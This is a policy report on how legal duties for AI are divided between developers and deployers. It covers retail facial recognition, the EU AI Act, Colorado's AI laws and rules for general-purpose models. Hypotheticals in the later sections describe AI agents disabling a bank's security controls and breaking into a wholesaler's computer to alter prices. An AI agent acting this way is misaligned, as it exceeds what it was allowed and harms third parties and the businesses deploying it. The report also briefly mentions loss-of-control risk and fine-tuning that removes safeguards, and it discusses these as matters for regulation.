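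| Testing on site | Deployer | The vendor states which image conditions the software needs | NEC's software had 0.07% errors on mugshots, but an earlier version missed about 15% of volunteers in London |
| Monitoring | Deployer | The vendor combines customers' reports and warns them about faults and changed thresholds | Poor notes in New Zealand left between 13 and 117 possible failures |
| Handling false positives | Deployer | The vendor discloses error rates at each threshold, and the operator of a shared list suspends disputed entries everywhere | British shoppers had to contact the supplier after a shop's mistake |
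| Training staff | Deployer | The vendor supplies examples of errors and a screen that does not encourage a match | People missed 25% to 50% of mismatches in experiments |

The evidence is strongest for the testing duties, because it comes from large measurements. The case for the monitoring duties relies more on reasoning and a few well-documented failures. Nobody appears to have compared shops that share error reports with shops that don't.

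### What if the deployer is too small?

One objection is that a corner shop cannot do all this. It may have only one person at the till, who has no one to ask for a second opinion and doesn't know how to read a table of error rates. If the law gave such a shop the same duties as a supermarket chain, the shop would probably ignore them or fill in the forms without doing the work.

Certified tests would leave businesses with less testing to do themselves. A laboratory could test each version of a product once and state the thresholds, watchlist sizes and image conditions for which the results hold. British policing already has something similar, though without a certificate. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (National Physical Laboratory, 2026) reports tests of the system at a range of thresholds and with watchlists of up to 180,000 faces. Any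 force with the same version can use the results. A shop with a certified product would still have to check its own cameras, but most shops could arrange fifty walks past them by volunteers.

Shops could also share an auditor. If a yearly audit of 100 shops cost £60,000, each would pay £600. The auditor could visit a sample of the shops, compare logs from all of them and notice a faulty update that no single shop would spot. A franchise's head office, a trade association or an insurer could organise this. The vendor should not choose the auditor, because that would give the auditor a reason to be lenient about the product. There is little public evidence on how well certificates or shared audits would work for shops.

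A small shop can also reduce the task by keeping a short watchlist. Mansfield's estimates for a list of 10,000 people at the default threshold imply about 26 false alerts a year in a shop with 500 visitors a day. If errors rise in proportion to the list's length, as is usually assumed, a list of 500 would produce only one or two. Poor CCTV pictures could increase that number, but the owner would have far fewer pictures to check. This is a good reason for a small shop to keep its own list of people who have been violent there rather than subscribe to a national one.

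Shops that still cannot check alerts or deal with complaints should not use the system. This may seem harsh on a shopkeeper who faces regular threats and may need warnings more than a large store with guards does. Such a shop could perhaps use alerts only as a signal to keep a distance or call for help, since a mistake would then do less harm. But the shopkeeper would have to make sure that employees did no more than that, and Rite Aid's employees often did more.

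## How do laws on high-risk AI divide the duties?

Regulators and courts have mostly dealt with face recognition under general laws on privacy, discrimination and unfair business practices. The European Union and the US state of Colorado have written laws specifically for AI that affects important decisions about people, and both laws give developers and deployers different duties. The EU AI Act requires the developer to do most of the preventive work and the deployer to use the system carefully. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required both parties to guard against discrimination, but in 2026, before it took effect, the state replaced it with one that relies mainly on disclosure.

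### The provider's duties in the EU

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products is also high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines remote biometric identification as identifying people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing them with a database. A shop that scans its visitors against a watchlist fits this description. The Act does not give the shop permission to scan them, so the shop must first find a lawful ground under data protection law, as Bunnings had to in Australia.

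The provider must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use suitable training data, test the system and design it so that people can oversee it. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. A general assurance like the one NEC gave in *Bridges* would probably not be enough.

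Before selling the system, the provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. The provider must also run a quality management system, sign a declaration of conformity and register the product, according to the text of Article 16 in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Most providers of listed systems do the assessment themselves. For biometric systems, an outside body must do it unless the provider has fully applied official European standards. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no number, so those standards will largely determine how strict the assessment is.

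Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse information about how the system performs after the sale, including information from deployers. This could give a vendor the combined error reports it needs to notice a faulty update. But in 2026 the EU dropped a planned compulsory template for this monitoring. The Commission must instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by September 2027. Vendors can now fit the monitoring to their own products, but if each records errors differently, a shop or regulator will find it hard to compare vendors.

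### The deployer's duties in the EU

The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight of the system to trained, competent people who have the authority to intervene. If the deployer controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. For a shop using face recognition, this presumably covers the camera images and the watchlist pictures. The blurred photographs on Rite Aid's watchlist would have been hard to defend under this rule.

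The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law, such as data protection law, requires otherwise. If it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, the deployer must stop using it and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. Serious incidents include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Wrongly removing someone from a shop could therefore count if it involved unlawful discrimination or misuse of personal data.

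People have a right to know when a listed system makes or helps make decisions about them. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

The Act does not expressly require a deployer to run a field test, so whether a shop has to test its own cameras depends largely on the vendor's instructions. A careful vendor could require a test at every site. Another could set such strict conditions for lighting and head position that few shops would meet them, and then blame the shops for any errors. The Act limits this tactic by making providers plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as correct use, but the vendor still has considerable influence over what its customer has to do.

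Some deployers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a listed system. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and businesses that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. They must describe who could be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system and how they will handle complaints, and report the results to the authorities. A police force would have to do this, but an ordinary supermarket would not, though it would normally need a separate data protection assessment. In similar cases a deployer may rely on the provider's existing assessment, although that cannot show how a particular police force will use the system.

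### Two people must confirm a match

The European Commission's *Article 14* bars a deployer from acting on a remote biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The provider must build this check into the system or specify it for the deployer, so a provider that left it out would be at fault, as would a deployer that skipped it.

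A shopkeeper working alone could not act on an alert without help. Recital 73, one of the Act's explanatory notes, says the two people may work for different organisations, so a remote checker could provide the second opinion. A small shop could then use the system, but the remote checker would see the customer only in pictures.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception removes a safeguard in areas where a wrong match can lead to arrest or deportation. The Act still bans most live face recognition by police in public places, and police generally need authorisation, either beforehand or within 48 hours, to search recorded images for a suspect. They don't need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

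Police also may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on such a search. This rule is weaker than Detroit's because a photo line-up could count as the additional evidence.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

Article 25 makes a deployer, or any other third party, take on the provider's duties if it does one of three things:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A supermarket chain might license a vendor's face recognition system and offer it to franchisees under the chain's brand.
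- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk. A security company might retrain a vendor's matching algorithm on its own footage.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer might use a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

If a company only adds its brand, a contract can allocate the duties differently. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose. As under the EU's product liability rules, a shop would probably not make a substantial modification by adjusting the match threshold within the vendor's range. If it bypassed the vendor's limits to set a lower threshold, it might become a provider, because nobody would have assessed the system at that setting.

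The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but must still help the new provider. The 2026 changes specify that it must supply enough technical documentation, disclose the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give access for testing. It can now be fined if it refuses. A provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with its component suppliers covering the information and access it needs. A company like Facewatch, which has licensed its matching software from other firms, would need such agreements if it offered its service in the EU.

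The duty to help does not apply if the original provider clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. In the chatbot example, the developer could put this in its terms and refuse to help the employer, who would then need a conformity assessment for software it cannot inspect. But the employer chose to use the chatbot for hiring, and it can avoid the problem by buying software made for that purpose. A manager might still start ranking applicants with the chatbot without realising that this makes the company a provider.

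### The 2026 delay and the weaker training duty

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. EU lawmakers said they delayed the duties because technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities. These are good reasons, since companies could otherwise have paid for assessments that later standards made useless. But the delay also leaves people without these protections for another 16 months in listed uses such as hiring and face recognition.

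For some systems the gap will last much longer, because the new duties generally do not apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If a vendor launched a face recognition product in November 2027 and was still selling new copies in 2029, neither the vendor nor a shop that bought one would owe the high-risk duties as long as the design stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but shops have no such deadline.

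This gives vendors a reason to launch early and avoid major updates, even though newer algorithms may make fewer mistakes. Competition will probably push many of them to update anyway. A buyer should ask when the vendor first sold the model in the EU, because two similar products could have very different legal protections.

The Omnibus also weakened the duty on AI literacy, which had applied to all providers and deployers since February 2025. They originally had to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI, but now have to "take measures to support" the development of that knowledge, without guaranteeing any individual's level. Lawmakers argued that the stricter duty did not suit every business and especially burdened small ones. The separate requirement for trained overseers of high-risk systems remains, but starts only in December 2027. Even then, a guard using an older face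 recognition system may be covered only by the weaker duty.

Deployers of high-risk systems may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, if strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that could cause serious harm or unlawful discrimination. This could make unequal error rates easier to find. Deployers must first establish that other data would not work, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The new provision does not require anyone to look for bias, so a deployer can choose to leave the checking to its vendor.

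### What Colorado repealed and what replaced it

The 2024 Colorado AI Act required both developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, lending and health care. It defined this discrimination as unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, age or disability. Employers would have needed risk management programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

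Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when software processes personal data and its output affects the outcome of a decision and is more than a minor factor in it.

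| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Both parties use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Developer | Documents the system, publishes a summary and reports discrimination it discovers | Gives deployers documentation and notice of important updates |
| Deployer, before use | Runs a risk management programme, assesses impacts and notifies people | Notifies people |
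| Deployer, after an unfavourable decision | Gives reasons and offers correction and an appeal | Explains the decision within 30 days and offers correction and human review |
| Small deployers | Some exemptions below 50 employees | No exemption based on size |

The new documentation must cover the system's intended uses, its known limitations and risks, the kinds of data used to train it, and instructions for monitoring and human review. Much of this is information a deployer cannot find out for itself. But the developer has to disclose only the limitations it knows about, and the Act does not require it to test for others. A developer that never compares error rates between groups therefore has no difference in error rates to report. In *Bridges*, the judges did not let the police rely on a similar lack of evidence.

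The rules on human review are more demanding. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the relevant evidence, and may not default to the software's output. A rejected job applicant can also ask for the name of the software and its developer, which could help people who would otherwise never learn that AI had played a part. However, the deployer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Applicants can also correct wrong facts but not the scores or predictions based on them.

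Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, companies will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before he can sue, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff time to oversee all the employers, lenders and landlords that use AI, enforcement will probably depend on complaints.

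### Who pays for discrimination in Colorado?

The Act also covers lawsuits under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. If software contributed to an unlawful decision, both the developer and the deployer may be liable, and the court must divide the fault between them. To sue Workday under federal law, Derek Mobley had to argue that it acted as the employers' agent. The Act's wording may make it easier to sue a vendor in Colorado. But the Act states that it creates no new right to sue, so courts will have to decide how much it changes.

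A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to. Any one of these meets the condition, so a developer could not avoid liability by banning automatic rejection in its terms while advertising that feature on its website. If an employer used a tool for a purpose the developer had never offered, the employer would be responsible for that choice.

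The Act also voids contract clauses that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Suppose a court awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the vendor 60% at fault and the employer 40%. Previously, if the contract made the employer cover the vendor's losses, the employer would have paid the whole amount. Under the new law, the vendor must pay its $60,000 share, which gives it a stronger reason to prevent discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

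An exception applies to uses the vendor did not intend, provided it supplied the required documentation. The vendor would not be liable for discrimination under the Act in that case, but an indemnity could still cover its legal costs. Both companies may also buy insurance, which makes the victim more likely to be paid.

### The xAI lawsuit

xAI, developer of the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado over the 2024 Act on 9 April 2026. It argued that the rules on discrimination would force developers to change their models' outputs to fit the state's views, violating the constitutional right to free speech. It also raised claims about interstate commerce, due process and equal protection, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

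The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. It argued that the Act would compel developers to discriminate based on protected characteristics, while allowing them to discriminate to promote diversity (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

All sides asked for a pause because the legislature was considering a new law. On 27 April a magistrate judge protected companies from penalties for any violation up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The National Law Review reports that xAI must make that request within 28 days of the state adopting its final rules. The attorney general also said in the joint motion, which StateScoop quotes, that he did not intend to enforce the 2024 Act or any replacement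 until he had finished making the rules.

The new Act may therefore take effect before anyone can enforce it. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that the suspension still applied. If the state adopted its final rules on 31 December, xAI would have until 28 January to file. Even if the court ruled that day, companies would be protected until 11 February, and a ruling would probably take much longer. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the compliance date.

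The replacement also makes the lawsuit harder to win. Both complaints challenged the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which no longer exists. xAI could still object to having to disclose information, but the new Act does not require a developer to change what its model produces.

### Was the change an improvement?

Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* reports that businesses had criticised the 2024 Act's broad risk management duties and impact assessments. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* says technology companies also warned that firms would avoid doing business in Colorado, and that the new law followed years of negotiation between these companies and supporters of stronger consumer protection. The best argument for the change is that a small landlord or employer may learn little from an impact assessment of software it cannot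 inspect. A clear notice and a second look at the decision cost less and directly help the person affected.

But an applicant can ask for a second look only after the system has produced a bad result. Someone reviewing one rejection cannot tell whether the software rejects older applicants more often, because that requires comparing many decisions. The 2024 Act gave both parties a reason to make such comparisons. Under the new one, the main incentive is the threat of a discrimination lawsuit, and a company that expects to be sued may be reluctant to create evidence against itself.

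Neither advocacy groups nor businesses are entirely satisfied with the new law. In October 2026, the privacy organisation EPIC and two other advocacy groups called for stronger rules to implement it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this offer would not be binding later. He also pointed out that the state had not published an estimate of what the rules would cost businesses. The 2024 Act never took effect, so there is no record of whether its assessments would have prevented discrimination.

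### A shop's false match under both laws

Suppose a shop adds a blurred CCTV picture to its watchlist. The software matches it to an innocent customer, and one guard glances at the alert and orders him to leave. If this happened in the EU after December 2027, with a system covered by the new rules, the vendor and the shop would each have had duties to meet.

| What went wrong | Vendor's duty in the EU | Shop's duty in the EU |
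|---|---|---|
| The picture was blurred | Explain what image quality the system needs | Follow the instructions and use suitable pictures |
| The software confused two faces | Test the system, state its accuracy and correct faults | Monitor errors and report serious problems |
| Only one guard checked | Build in or specify a check by two people | Have two trained people confirm the match separately |
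| The customer did not know why he had to leave | Provide information that helps staff interpret the alert | Tell customers about the system and, if the decision affected him significantly, explain its role |

The shop broke the rule on checking matches. The vendor might also be at fault if it had not provided for that check or had never said that blurred pictures were unsuitable. Either could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. The lower figure applies to small businesses, so a shop with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €30,000. The customer could complain to the authorities, but would have to seek compensation under other laws. The Act has no equivalent of the FTC's rule that Rite Aid must remove a picture after two errors.

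Neither party would have owed the customer anything under either of Colorado's AI laws, because those laws don't cover decisions about who may enter an ordinary shop. The new Act also exempts most health-care organisations from its main duties, except in employment decisions. This exemption would normally include pharmacies, even though some of Rite Aid's customers had to leave without their medicines. The customer could still use existing consumer protection or discrimination laws.

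If the shop's hiring software confuses a job applicant with someone who has a criminal record, Colorado's new law would require the shop to explain the rejection within 30 days, let the applicant correct the record and, where commercially reasonable, have a trained person reconsider the decision. The EU Act would give the applicant a right to an explanation but not to a new decision, though data protection law might. The EU Act would also have required the vendor to look for this kind of error before selling the software. Colorado's law would have required the vendor to warn the shop only if the vendor already knew about the problem.

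## What duties are proposed for developers and deployers of general-purpose models?

The EU's high-risk rules depend on what a system is for, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose when its developer releases it. Lawmakers have therefore written separate rules for these models. The rules have applied in the EU since August 2025 and in California since January 2026, and they put nearly all the duties on the developer. A business that only uses a model gets its duties mainly from the high-risk rules, older laws on privacy and discrimination, and its contract with the supplier.

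### What every model developer owes in the EU

The AI Act distinguishes the provider of a model from the provider of an AI system built on it. If a software company builds a medical note-taking tool on a lab's language model and sells it to a hospital, the lab is the model's provider, the software company is the system's provider and the hospital is the deployer. A bank that builds an assistant for its own staff on a rented model may be both the system's provider and its deployer.

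The European Commission decides which models count as general-purpose mainly by their training compute, the number of arithmetic steps used to train them, measured in floating point operations (FLOP). According to its *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, however much compute its training used.

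The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

The information the developer gives to companies that build on the model matters most for dividing the safety work. It covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, technical specifications, integration instructions, and the type and origin of its training data. The developer must offer this information without being asked, but may protect its trade secrets.

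This package does not include error rates for particular jobs, and a developer could hardly measure them for every job its customers might use the model for. The company that makes the note-taking tool would have to measure for itself how often the model leaves an allergy out of a patient's notes. The hospital, as a deployer, has no right to the package and depends on what that company passes on.

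Developers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare either set of documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. The argument for this exemption is that anyone can inspect a model whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. But this public material does not show where the model failed in the developer's tests, so companies that are completely free to adapt a model may get the least help doing it safely.

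A developer outside the EU can also pass its duties on. If it clearly excludes the EU market, but a customer still builds the model into a product and sells that product there, the customer becomes the model's provider. The customer would then have to document how the model was trained, even though it didn't train it. A customer should check the supplier's terms for such an exclusion before building.

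### Models with systemic risk

Developers of the most advanced models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can add other models. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the threshold, which can be before training has finished. The developer may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but not that safeguards make an advanced model safe enough to be exempt from these duties.

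Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the developer must carry out "state of the art" evaluation, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model behave dangerously. It must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A risk is systemic if it comes from the model's advanced capabilities and could affect public health, security, fundamental rights or society on a large scale.

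A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the code's safety and security chapter requires every developer that follows it to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. Developers must also look for other systemic risks.

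The developer must test the model as people will use it, including with software tools that let it act over many steps. It must bring in independent evaluators and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must restrict the model or hold it back. After release, the developer must keep monitoring the model, using incident reports and user feedback.

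The Code also divides duties within the developer's organization. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a developer must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring risk management, and providing assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work.

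Gardhouse and colleagues write that following the Code creates a presumption of compliance. However, under Article 53, only developers that follow official European standards receive the formal presumption. Developers may still rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance with that article. A developer that follows neither a code nor the standards must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

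Even after all this testing, a deployer may know little about how the model will perform in its own business, because a system that does well at the developer's site may do badly at a customer's. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine. After a poor first attempt, an improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish.

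### Who enforces the EU rules

National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, but only the European Commission enforces those on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). If a hospital's AI tool goes wrong, a national authority may therefore investigate the tool while the Commission investigates the model inside it.

The European Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order safety measures, restrict or recall the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission says that it prefers technical discussions with developers and that most of the relevant ones have signed the Code. Its AI Office nevertheless sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according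 to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A company that builds on a model can complain if the developer withholds information. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) promises confidential handling but does not accept anonymous complaints. A small company that depends on one developer may hesitate to use it, because the developer could probably guess who had complained. The channel is not open to a business that only uses a finished product.

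### When a company that adapts a model becomes its provider

A company that fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on its own data, can take on a developer's duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), as reproduced by PPC Land (2025), the company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indication of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

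Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) multiplied by the amount of training data. A common estimate is 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. Suppose a lab trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

- Original training: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP
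- Threshold for a modifier: one third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP

A hospital group fine-tunes the model on a million patient notes of about 1,000 tokens each, a billion tokens in all:

- Fine-tuning: 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^9 = 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP

The group's modification uses one five-thousandth of the threshold compute. Because the model has the same number of parameters in both calculations, the comparison depends only on the amount of training data. To reach the threshold, the group would need 5 trillion tokens, a third of what the lab used and more than any hospital has in its notes. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold, but expects more to do so as companies use more compute for them.

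If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission instead uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for all others.

| Original model | Threshold if the compute is known | Threshold if it is unknown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, no systemic risk | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 63 times lower |
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | 1 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3 times lower |
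| 3 × 10^26 FLOP, systemic risk | 1 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 30 times lower |

The hospital group would still be well below the threshold. But a company that used 10^23 FLOP to modify the first model would become a provider only because the lab had kept its compute figure secret. The European Commission lists compute in the documentation for the authorities, but not among the items for companies that build on the model. A company planning a large modification should ask for the figure in its contract.

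Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the guidelines do not say whether compute from repeated modifications is added together. If a company used 0.8 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the first model in each of three years, no single round would reach the threshold, but the total of 2.4 × 10^24 would. The Act counts compute cumulatively elsewhere, so a cautious company would add up the rounds.

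A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model usually has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to pose it too, and the company must meet all the duties for such models. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen the effect of such a large change. This implies that the original developer should allow for smaller changes in its own risk assessment.

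The threshold's weakness is that training compute doesn't measure how dangerous the resulting model is. A company can weaken a model's safeguards with very little training, sometimes by accident, and can create other risks without any training. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg give the example of a maintenance assistant that looks up answers in a company's manuals. If the manuals are out of date, a worker who follows the assistant's instructions could be injured.

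The Commission could still treat a small but dangerous modification as significant, since the one-third figure is only indicative. Most companies will probably rely on the figure, especially because the Commission's FAQ presents it as the dividing line. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days of discovering them. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

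New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a payments news site, reported in November 2026 that it will require developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

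None of these laws imposes safety duties on a business that only uses a model. Even a company that fine-tunes a model is outside SB 53 unless it uses that much compute itself. In California, businesses can at least read the developer's public report on a new model, which must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

This focus is reasonable because only a handful of companies train such models, so a state can supervise them all, and because deployers can do little about catastrophic misuse. But a developer can report only the incidents it knows about. If a bank's AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) starts disabling security controls, the bank may notice first. These laws do not require the bank to tell the developer, so the 72-hour or 15-day reporting period may start late or never.

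### Three federal proposals

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on the most advanced models, none of which was law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them that day in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

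| Proposal | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for unintended actions that harm third parties |

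Approval before release would catch a dangerous model before anyone could misuse it. But the regulator would have to judge the model without knowing what customers will connect it to, and those customers might do less of their own testing once it was approved. The FRONTIER Act would be less of a burden on companies, but without binding standards a developer may not know in advance what would lead the government to block its model.

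The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act draft most directly affects how responsibility is split between developer and deployer. Suppose a shop tells an AI purchasing agent to find the cheapest stock, and the agent breaks into a wholesaler's computer to change the prices. Neither the shop nor the developer intended this. Under ordinary negligence law, the wholesaler would have to show that one of them had been careless, which is hard when the evidence lies inside a model. Under the draft, the wholesaler could hold the developer liable. The developer is the only party that can correct the behaviour for every customer at once, and is more likely than a shop to be able to pay damages.

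However, the shop decided which passwords the agent had, how much it could spend and whether anyone approved its actions. If the developer always paid, the shop would have less reason to set limits. A rule that let the developer recover part of the cost from a careless deployer would keep both careful. The rule should also stop the developer from using an indemnity to pass the whole cost to its customers, as Colorado's new law does for discrimination. Courts would also need to know whose intentions count, since the deployer may want an action that the developer did not intend.

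Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start even if Congress passed it.

### Matching duties to information and capability

In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, offer voluntary guidance, mainly for developers of large models. As a general rule for dividing the work, they recommend that an organisation take responsibility for a task if it has enough information and ability to act usefully, could develop that ability, or has substantially more information or ability than others in the supply chain.

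For the note-taking tool, this would mean that the lab tests for dangerous capabilities, because it has the experts and full access to the model. The toolmaker would collect error reports from all its hospitals. Each hospital would check samples of the notes against what its doctors remember of the consultations, because nobody else can make that comparison.

The rule improves on Teichmann's capability principle by including abilities that an organisation could develop, so a hospital could not excuse itself by saying it had never learned to test the tool. The rule also lets two parties share a task when both can do something useful.

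But each organisation judges its own position. The lab may believe the toolmaker knows the use best, while the toolmaker believes the lab knows the model best, so each may in good faith leave a test to the other. A regulator or a contract would have to name the party responsible for each task, though the rule could still guide that decision.

### Regulating companies that adapt models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) covers companies and individuals that modify somebody else's model, but not businesses that use a model as it is. It compares direct rules for these downstream developers, rules that reach them through the original developer, and reliance on liability law or voluntary guidance.

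Rules that apply directly to downstream developers might require them to register, test their modified models, restore safeguards they had weakened or report incidents. A regulator could then act directly against a dangerous modification, and well-meaning companies would know what to do. Williams and colleagues would limit such rules to developers whose modifications are likely to raise a risk to an unacceptable level, and to cases where the rules would meaningfully reduce that risk.

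It is difficult to identify in advance which downstream developers will make dangerous modifications. A threshold based on staff or compute is easy to apply but misses small, dangerous modifications. A rule for anyone with "reason to believe" that a change is dangerous fits the purpose better, but leaves companies unsure whether it covers them. Downstream developers are also numerous and spread around the world, and some lack the access to test a model properly. The cost of compliance could drive small companies out of the market while malicious ones ignore the rules.

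The alternative is to make the original developer control what others do with its model. The developer could screen customers, watch for suspicious fine-tuning on its servers and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. It could also build in a safety margin for likely modifications, or block fine-tuning above a limit such as 10% of the original compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that limit would be 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or fine-tuning on 1.5 trillion tokens. It would stop very large modifications but not small ones that remove safeguards.

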